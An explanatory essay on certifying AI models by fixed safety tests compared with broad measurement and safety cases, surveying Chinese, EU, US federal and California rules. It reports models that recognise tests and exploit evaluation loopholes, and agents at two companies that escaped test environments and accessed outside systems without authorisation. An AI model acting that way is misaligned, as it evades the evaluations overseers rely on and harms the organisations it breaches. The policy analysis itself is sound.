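# Fixed safety tests and the evidence needed to approve an AI model

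## What it means to certify an AI model by fixed tests

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and both companies and governments rely on the results when they decide what may go on the market. They need tests because nobody can tell from a model's design what dangers it poses. A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Anyone who wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into a company's network, has to test it.

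After testing, a regulator, or a body acting for one, may issue a *certification*, which declares that a particular model meets a stated requirement. The requirement can be a list of tests with a pass mark for each. A model that passes them all then counts as compliant, whatever else people know or don't know about it. Critics call such rules checkbox-style. They fear that regulators will certify models nobody has properly assessed, because a regulator may learn little about a model's risk from a pass.

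### Tests, thresholds and standards

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Ability and tendency need separate tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break evaluations into their components, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a regulator worries about hacking. The evaluators choose a task, in this case taking control of a practice server with a known flaw. They record the exact model version, the tools it may use and its computing budget, because a different set-up may give a different result. They write the model's instructions (the *prompt*) and let it make 100 attempts. Then they compute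 a metric, the share of attempts that succeed, and compare it with a baseline such as an older model's success rate. Carro and colleagues advise against relying on that number alone. It makes models easy to rank, but knowing when and why a model fails is often much more important.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred multiple-choice questions on virology with an answer key, which people use to compare models. *Red-teaming* means deliberate attempts by testers to make a model produce harmful results. Its great advantage over a benchmark is that testers can change their approach as they learn how the model responds. But their findings, including a finding of no problems, also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they had, how many rounds of testing they did and which tools the model could use. Bengio and colleagues report doubts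 about whether red-teaming gives reproducible results at all. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to a fixed list of tests.

A *threshold* is the score or capability level at which a model fails a test or triggers further duties. Some thresholds are numbers, and others are described in words. In the developers' safety policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, xAI and Magic tie their thresholds to benchmark scores, while OpenAI defines its "High" level as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm. A numerical threshold leaves people less room to argue about whether a model has crossed it, though they can still argue about why it was set at that number.

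The word *standard* carries more authority than "test". In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) adopt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional body. In older fields, people agree on the standard first and then use evaluations to check products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that this order is reversed in AI. Tests appear first, often from the companies that sell the models, and companies and officials then speak of them as though they had gone through the same slow process of agreement. New benchmarks keep appearing, with little consensus about which suits which purpose, so a company can choose those that make its model look good. Abdu and Jacobs focus on legitimacy and do not measure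 how often companies do this, but the possibility gives anyone who relies on a certificate a reason to ask who chose the tests.

### Three ways of asking for evidence

A *fixed-test standard* counts a model as compliant once it passes specified tests. The rule-maker sets the tests and thresholds in advance, for example "takes control of the practice server in fewer than 20 of 100 attempts". The assessor then only has to run the tests or check that somebody ran them properly. Such standards are appealing because they are predictable. A developer knows beforehand what it must achieve, and two assessors should reach the same verdict.

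*Broad measurement*, also called "comprehensive metrics", means reporting many graded results, with margins, trends and uncertainty, instead of a list of passes. For the practice server, a developer would report the success rate, the range of true rates consistent with the data, the distance to any threshold and the success rates of its earlier models. No single result is enough to decide whether the model may go on sale, so somebody has to read the whole report and judge.

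A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes down a claim, such as "customers of this service cannot use the model to break into a defended network", then the reasons for believing it and the assumptions behind those reasons. The evidence may well include a pass on a fixed test, and the regulator examines whether that pass supports the claim.

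### What the word "pass" leaves out

If model A succeeds in 5 of its 100 attempts on the practice server and model B succeeds in 19, both pass because they are below the 20% threshold. A regulator who receives only the word "pass" cannot tell the two apart or see that B was one percentage point from failing. New versions of a model usually succeed more often than old ones, so B's successor will probably fail. A regulator who had the scores could start preparing for that now.

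Both models did pass. If the people who set the limit had good reason to accept anything below 20%, both models are acceptable today, and the regulator has lost only a warning that B is close to the limit. That loss matters more if the reasons for the limit were weak, or if B's eventual users have better tools than its testers had. A small error is then enough to make B unacceptable, while A is still well within the limit.

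Publishing test scores helps only when the scores reflect how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a regulator comparing the scores would not have noticed the problem.

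Testing may show that a model is safe enough for its stated use, show that it is unsafe, or leave *insufficient evidence* for either conclusion. A label that allows only "pass" or "fail" can't distinguish these three findings, so insufficient evidence has to count as one or the other. Under most fixed lists of tests it will count as a pass, because a model fails only if some test produces a failing score.

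*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ for all the behaviours and capabilities that matter where people will use the model, and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ for those that evaluation has adequately characterised. Good scores within the second set do not show whether the model is safe in the parts of the first set that lie outside it. If a model is tested only for hacking, for example, a pass provides no evidence about its capabilities in biology. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that when red-teamers identify no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources.

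In 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had shown neither that the models posed this danger nor that they didn't. A rule that fails only models with a demonstrated danger would have allowed their release without extra safeguards, while a rule that requires proof of safety would have blocked it. The companies instead treated "we cannot rule it out" as a separate finding with its own response.

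### Wrong decisions and unsupported ones

A regulator can make two familiar errors about a model. *False approval* is approving a model whose risk is above the accepted level. *Wrongful refusal* is rejecting a model whose risk is within that level, which harms the developer and everyone who would have benefited from the model. Whether a decision is an error depends on the model's real risk, which nobody knows for certain when the regulator decides.

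Approving a model on insufficient evidence is a different kind of fault. It depends on what was in the *safety file* (all the evidence a developer gives a regulator about one model) on the day of approval, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A lift inspector who signs the certificate without looking at the cable has done the job badly, even if the cable turns out to be sound.

Suppose a regulator approves ten models on files that leave the main risk unresolved, and one in ten models with such files is too dangerous. On average, one of the ten approvals will turn out badly, and the regulator could not have known from the files which one. Someone who judges the regulator by outcomes will find that one mistake only after the harm, while someone who reviews the files can find, before any harm, that all ten approvals lacked sufficient evidence. The nine harmless models will also look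 like a track record, and people will cite them as a reason to keep approving models on the same thin evidence. This does not mean the regulator should automatically refuse such models, since most of those ten refusals would have blocked a model that was not too dangerous.

### How the worry arose

People have doubted pass-or-fail tests for about as long as they have proposed regulating advanced AI by testing it. In 2023 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *Safety standards* on the forum LessWrong. Clymer defined a safety standard as a policy, adopted by a developer or imposed by law, that combines a condition tracking how dangerous a system is with obligations that begin once a system meets the condition. In Clymer's example, the condition is that a system can replicate on its own, which means roughly that it could run copies of itself and earn enough to pay for the computing.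 Its developer must then spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits over a month before deploying it. A national agency might set and enforce such standards, much as the US Food and Drug Administration requires safety tests of many drugs.

In this design the regulator starts its work when it receives a test result, whereas under a fixed-test standard it would stop there if the result was good. Clymer expected the agency to hire outside experts to produce evidence about a capability and then to judge that evidence subjectively. One possible obligation was a "safety argument", meant to shift the burden of evidence from the auditors to the developer.

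Clymer still saw a use for tests with an unambiguous procedure, because a regulator can pay bounties to auditors who get a system to show a capability. Such tests could be binary, such as whether the system can beat every human competitor at the hacking contest of the DEF CON security conference. They could also be continuous, such as how much money the system can talk a typical American out of within half an hour. Clymer preferred continuous tests because they allow forecasting. With results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, a regulator could draw a trend line and estimate whether GPT-6 would meet the condition. Forecasting mattered because direct testing might be too expensive before release. A whole industry would try to use GPT-6 to develop biotechnology, and no developer or auditor could match that effort. A regulator could not draw a trend line from two binary passes, like those of models A and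 B.

A later proposal, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026), would use forecasting models to estimate the probability of specific disasters up to 12 months ahead, based on the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. The forecasts would trigger regulation before any red team had found a dangerous capability. Clymer later wrote a report on safety cases and defended them in a discussion on LessWrong, under the name joshc, but guessed that most safety evidence would consist of capable people having searched hard for a failure and found none. If that guess is right, a safety case can make explicit that the search may have missed a failure, but it cannot rule that out.

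Also in 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* set out a fuller regulatory scheme that went beyond tests. It combined a process for setting standards, reporting duties to let regulators see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to enforce compliance.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined how well the tests worked in practice. The British research institute interviewed 16 people, most of them in early 2024. Four worked for AI developers, four for independent evaluation organisations, and the other eight came from academia and civil society, a group that included a consultant and one government body. The interviewees thought evaluations were useful but immature. They warned that tests could flag acceptable models as dangerous, wasting investigators' time, and could miss harmful ones. They also expected gaming, because a company that knows the exact tests can train its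 model to pass them without reducing the underlying risk. One interviewee described a culture of wilful ignorance in some companies, which avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them to account for flaws discovered later.

The institute concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model is safe. It ranked three uses for them, from most to least workable at the time: exploring risks in general, investigating a particular model or company, and licensing or mandatory testing before release. This ranking is consistent with its earlier argument that regulators should approve such models before they reach the market, with test results as one part of the evidence. Some interviewees thought even the best tests were pointless if the results had no consequences. But consequences would also increase the risk of gaming, because companies will train harder for a pass that is worth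 more. The sixteen interviews provide informed opinion, partly from people who evaluate models for a living, but they don't measure how often tests err. Still, the UK government's own testers were just as modest about their work. The institute quotes the country's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) as saying that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'".

Since then, tests have multiplied and certifying a model has become harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it was more common than a year earlier for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and in real use. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and there is no established mechanism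 for validating that decision before a model is released.

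## What regulators receive under today's rules

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The developer decides whether the model is safe enough, and officials see part of the evidence, sometimes only after release. China requires companies to register a public AI service before launch, and the process includes fixed tests.

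| Rules | Evidence officials receive | Who chooses the tests | Who can stop a model | Thin evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI services | Assessment report with pass rates | A standards committee sets the numbers; the company writes the questions | Internet regulator, by refusing registration | The company must support each finding of compliance |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer's test results and its reasons for going ahead | The developer, within rules on quality | The developer first, the European Commission afterwards | The developer must leave a safety margin; the Commission can ask for more or run its own tests |
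| US: Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies, in secret | Nobody under the order | No provision |
| California: SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | The developer | Nobody before release; the state can fine afterwards | No provision |

### China's question bank and pass rates

China's rules come closest to a fixed-test standard. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The criteria come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued in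 February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 text.

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Eight of the risks are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are forms of discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The assessors, who may be the company's own staff, draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the service's answers by hand. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

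A service could reach 90% by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so the committee added two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The service is tested on a random sample of at least 300 questions from each bank. One bank holds questions that the service should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The other holds questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and ethnic groups, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. People also inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and 96% must be acceptable.

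A company can run all of this before it applies, and it knows in advance what result it needs. But the committee set only the number of questions and the pass marks. Each company writes its own questions, so two services can both score 90% on tests of very different difficulty. The pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, whether they are embarrassing or dangerous. And since most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, officials may not be able to tell even from a perfect report whether the model can break into a computer network. This last limitation is a problem only if someone treats registration as proof of general safety. Counting unacceptable answers is a reasonable way to control what a public chatbot tells its users, which was the main purpose.

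The assessor must mark every clause of the standard as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. There is no label for insufficient evidence, but a company that marks a clause as compliant must have enough material to support it, and one that falls short must explain why. Missing paperwork therefore doesn't automatically count as a pass, although a risk that nobody put on the list still does.

### The developer's own argument in the European Union

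Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, in practice some of the most capable models on the market, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It does not set fixed test questions or a pass mark.

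Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way of complying. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their opening statement in the relevant part of the Code, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR. Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information because the regulator knows less about its methods.

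The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers who sign it to assess four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For each danger, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin that must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and users who get round the safeguards.

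If the 20% limit from the practice-server example were the boundary of a tier, model B's developer would have to explain why a margin of one percentage point was enough even though customers might have better tools than the testers. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, so the developer could argue that one point was enough.

A signatory to the Code may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If its tests are inconclusive, it has not made that determination, and on a plain reading it must restrict the model or add safeguards and assess it again. The Code therefore makes insufficient evidence a reason to wait, which few fixed lists of tests do. The weakness of this rule is that the developer itself judges the risks of a product it wants to sell.

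### What goes into a Model Report

The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, in a *Model Report*. Of all the documents that today's rules produce, this comes closest to a complete safety file. It includes:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding
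- all evaluation results that bear on those risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities
- comparisons with human performance, where they exist, and between versions of the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
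- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality permits
- the developer's plans for the model over the next six months

The random samples can show why a model failed a test, which the score does not. If a transcript shows that a model failed to take over a server because its login had expired, the failure is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. The samples also let the AI Office check the developer's interpretation of its own tests, although five transcripts can easily miss a problem that appears in one attempt out of fifty.

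The report combines broad measurement with something close to a safety case. The developer chooses the tests, but the Code sets conditions on how it runs them. Testers need relevant expertise and must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as likely misusers could. They should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks.

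The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later. Until then, the AI Office has an interim version with the justification and any major changes in the risk landscape, but not the full test results, so millions of people could be using the model before a regulator sees those results.

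Under the Code, developers must also keep the report current after release, when there is real use to learn from. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months, and sooner if a serious incident or a new testing method undermines the original justification. They must report serious incidents separately. Kodama and Chen list deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

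### The exemption for similar models

Signatories normally have to test a model themselves and also bring in independent outside evaluators. They don't need the outside evaluators if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already accepted, called the *safe reference model*. A company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product might use this exemption.

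The comparison has three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and small gains that add no material risk. Finally, there must be no reasonable grounds, including known differences between the two models, to suspect a material increase in risk.

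The benchmark comparison is the closest thing in the Code to a fixed test. It probably avoids wasted effort, since repeating weeks of outside testing on a weaker copy of a well-studied model would teach a regulator very little. But the comparison is only as good as the reference model. A model can serve as the reference if its developer has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has received the report, whether or not the Office agrees with it. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without a Model Report, provided that the developer knows enough about it and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In that case, the absence of bad news partly replaces evidence that should be there. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information about the reference model, and a developer whose reference loses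 its status has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A developer may also go without outside evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is one of the few provisions in these rules for handling a specific gap in the evidence, but it doesn't specify how much caution the developer should add.

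### What the Commission can do about a thin file

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists 2 August 2027 as the compliance date for models released before August 2025.

If a developer's file contains too little information, the European Commission can start by requesting more. *Article 91* of the Act lets it demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

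If the answers are still insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, insufficient information is reason enough for an evaluation, so officials needn't first show that the model is dangerous. They can also investigate a systemic risk directly, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for source code, the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging during the tests, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the testers tried. Outside experts must be independent of the developer, and the Commission looks at their contracts with AI companies over at least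 the previous 12 months. These rules have applied only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so there is little experience of how they work.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask for added safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, so it is unclear whether thin evidence alone could justify one. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer whose file leaves a question open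 may not have broken any rule, unless the gap shows that it failed in its duty to evaluate the model.

The Commission may also reopen a closed case if it later discovers that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

All this depends on staff who can read the files and run the tests. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody in the office was assigned to track frontier AI developments.

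### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies got out of their test environments. An OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

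This was the first use of the procedure for cases with too little evidence. The AI Office decided that the evidence it had was not enough and asked for more, without having to call either company's models safe or unsafe. It had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

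The case may depend on what the Act covers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risk throughout a model's life, including its development, but the Code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend its scope. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's claim to evidence is weakest for the testing period, when these agents did their damage.

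### A secret benchmark in the United States

The US federal government receives evidence about new models by agreement with developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

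The order's threshold only selects models for closer examination. A model that scores below it doesn't receive a certificate, as it would for passing a fixed-test standard. Developers therefore have less reason to advertise a misleadingly low score, but such a score is just as harmful, because a dangerous model could avoid the closer examination.

Secrecy keeps a company from training its model on the test questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

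Access to the model itself can be better evidence than any report, because officials can run whatever tests they like instead of relying on the developer's choice. But they may not have long. The order's maximum is barely longer than the twenty business days, or about four weeks, that the EU's Code considers appropriate for evaluating most risks, and a developer may offer less. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not become a covered model because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

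The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance before release. If the government's testers have no answer by the thirtieth day, the order does not delay the developer, and it gives no instructions for recording or reporting an inconclusive result. The detailed testing framework might include them. The White House completed the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. Until officials publish it, outsiders can't tell what a developer has agreed to or what the government promised in return.

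### Promises with dates

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further voluntary accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

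These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, which the accord alone did not. But a company can meet all of them without producing any test results. It has to hire an auditor by a set date, but the auditor has no deadline to finish, and nothing on the list requires sending the findings to the government. The companies write their own minimum standards. The commitments give nobody the power to stop a model, and they don't cover what should happen if an auditor can't reach a conclusion. An auditor with good access could still learn a lot, and the first useful sign will be whether any company publishes its auditor's findings.

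Binding federal rules would need a new law. The MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act were still proposals in early December 2026, so no regulator was receiving evidence under them.

### State laws that hold companies to their own plans

A California law, SB 53, already applies to developers who have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each of these larger developers must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its models from theft. Kodama and Chen stress that the framework is legally binding. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

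The state asks the developer to write down a procedure and then holds the developer to it, without choosing the tests or setting a pass mark. This lets developers adopt better methods as they appear, whereas a list of tests fixed in law would soon go out of date. But a developer that commits to stop at a stated score takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider all relevant evidence", because its promise is easier to break. This is true even if the first developer is more careful.

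When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it. The state may therefore never receive incident reports about some of the most informative failures.

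Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. California thus asks for information that the EU may struggle to get, given the argument over its research exemption. The office does not receive the test results behind the summaries. Employees can fill some of the gaps, because the law protects those who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Without such reports, a regulator who has only summaries may have no way to learn that one of them is misleading.

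New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks, which should leave companies less room for vague commitments. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, defends this approach as the right starting point, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That argument is stronger against a list of tests written into a statute than against a duty to hand over complete results, which a state could demand without deciding in advance which tests a company must run.

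## Choosing between fixed tests, broad measurement and safety cases

If a developer must hand over complete results rather than pass a list of tests with set pass marks, somebody still has to decide which results are good enough. A safety case also lets the developer choose the evidence. Carmakers, oil companies and air forces have worked under such rules for decades. The rules have saved lives, but disasters have also happened under them.

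### Actions, outcomes and management

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target one cause of a harm or the harm as a whole. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study of dangerous industries, uses this scheme to distinguish four types of rule.

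| What the rule does | Example from older industries | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes a specific action | Install a particular type of valve | Run a named hacking test before release |
| Sets a specific outcome | An electrical component passes a test for shock resistance | The model takes control of the practice server in fewer than 20 of 100 attempts |
| Requires a management process | Analyse threats and run a safety management programme | Write a safety case and keep it up to date |
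| Makes firms answer for the harm itself | Avoid a transport accident | Pay for the damage a model causes |

A fixed-test standard specifies an action (run this test) and an outcome (stay below this score), but not how the developer achieves that outcome. The developer might remove hacking manuals from the training data, train the model to refuse or add a filter, just as a carmaker facing an emissions limit can change the fuel mixture or make the car lighter. This freedom lets each firm find its cheapest solution, even if that solution works only in the test.

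The National Academies group safety cases with rules that require a management process. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that such rules can be effective when firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring the results they care about. Both conditions hold at least partly for advanced AI. However, these rules are ambiguous because people disagree about what counts as good management.

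Where broad measurement belongs in the table depends on its purpose. A duty to publish scores counts as a specific action if the aim is to inform buyers and officials, and as a management rule if the aim is to make a firm notice and deal with problems. For example, a developer that has to graph its models' hacking scores at every release will find it hard to ignore an increase.

People use the labels loosely. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give car crash tests as an example of regulation by principles, arguing that carmakers must meet broad safety objectives but need not follow set testing procedures. But US regulators did set the test, down to the body size of the dummies. Carmakers could choose the car's design but not the test. An AI developer under a fixed-test standard is in the same position.

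### Fixed tests and the lives they saved

Fixed tests are hard for officials to manipulate. An official who wants to favour a national champion, or to punish a company that has criticised the minister, can do little with a result of 12 successes against a limit of 20. Schuett and colleagues list legal certainty, cheap enforcement and formally equal treatment among the advantages of specific rules, and warn that looser principles can lead to biased or arbitrary decisions. Small companies benefit in particular because they can learn what they have to achieve without hiring lawyers or getting to know the regulator. A test that takes an afternoon can also keep pace with developers that release a new version every few months, which a panel of experts reading an argument probably can't do.

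Fixed tests have also saved lives. US rules required new cars to protect dummies in a test crash, and carmakers increasingly met this requirement by installing airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that frontal airbags had saved about 42,900 lives by 2012. Not all of these lives were saved because of the test, since Congress later made airbags compulsory and some buyers would have paid for them anyway.

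The test also had a deadly flaw, because the early dummies were the size of an average adult man and carmakers built airbags that inflated at a speed suited to him. As Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, these airbags killed children and smaller adults in the front seat in otherwise minor accidents. The road safety agency estimated that airbags caused more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. On these figures, airbags saved well over 100 people for each one they killed. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes.

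A list of precedents drawn from scandals and inquiries will make fixed tests look worse than they are, because it leaves out the successes, such as crashes that passengers survived unhurt.

The airbag rules improved, though, because cars crash every day and investigators could see who had died and why. If an AI model helps somebody start an epidemic, it may happen once and without warning, so a regulator can't plan to correct the test afterwards.

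### When the product recognises the test

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles, as Yacobucci (2015) reported for the Congressional Research Service.

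Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes an earlier case that the EPA dealt with. In the 1990s, manufacturers programmed truck engines to run cleanly at the speeds and loads of the official test and to pollute more on the open road. The trucks emitted over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers disputed the charge that they had fitted illegal devices, but agreed to pay $83 million. Testing more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque did not prevent this, because the manufacturers knew which combinations would be tested.

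The airbag and diesel problems need different remedies. The airbag engineers wanted to save lives but had a misleading target, so better dummies helped a great deal. Volkswagen's software could have recognised additional laboratory tests too, and the deception was discovered only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, even though nobody programmed them to.

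A defender of fixed tests can reply that the case against Volkswagen was so strong because the limit was fixed. Once measurements in traffic showed emissions at 40 times the standard, the company had little room to dispute the violation. If the rule had only required "reasonably low" emissions, its lawyers could have argued over what that meant. On this view, regulators should keep the limit fixed and vary the test, for example with unannounced checks. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, doesn't want to abandon outcome rules either, and asks regulators to examine how they would enforce each alternative before they choose.

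Even with unannounced checks, a uniform test can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, because people use language models for almost anything. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) find it reasonable to put an AI-assisted braking system through the same test as any other brakes, because everyone knows what brakes are for. For general-purpose models, they would instead require companies to keep looking for possible harms and dealing with them. They cite encouraging results from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that adopted laws on prevention planning, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for safety in a similar way. In both fields, as with cars, people could count the harm and see whether the rules were working.

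### Broad measurement and the missing limit

Full scores show margins and trends, and they also make it easier for a regulator to change the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 successes in 100, and officials learn next year that 10 are already dangerous because criminals have better tools. They would have to retest every approved model if they had recorded only passes, but with the scores they could quickly identify which models to look at.

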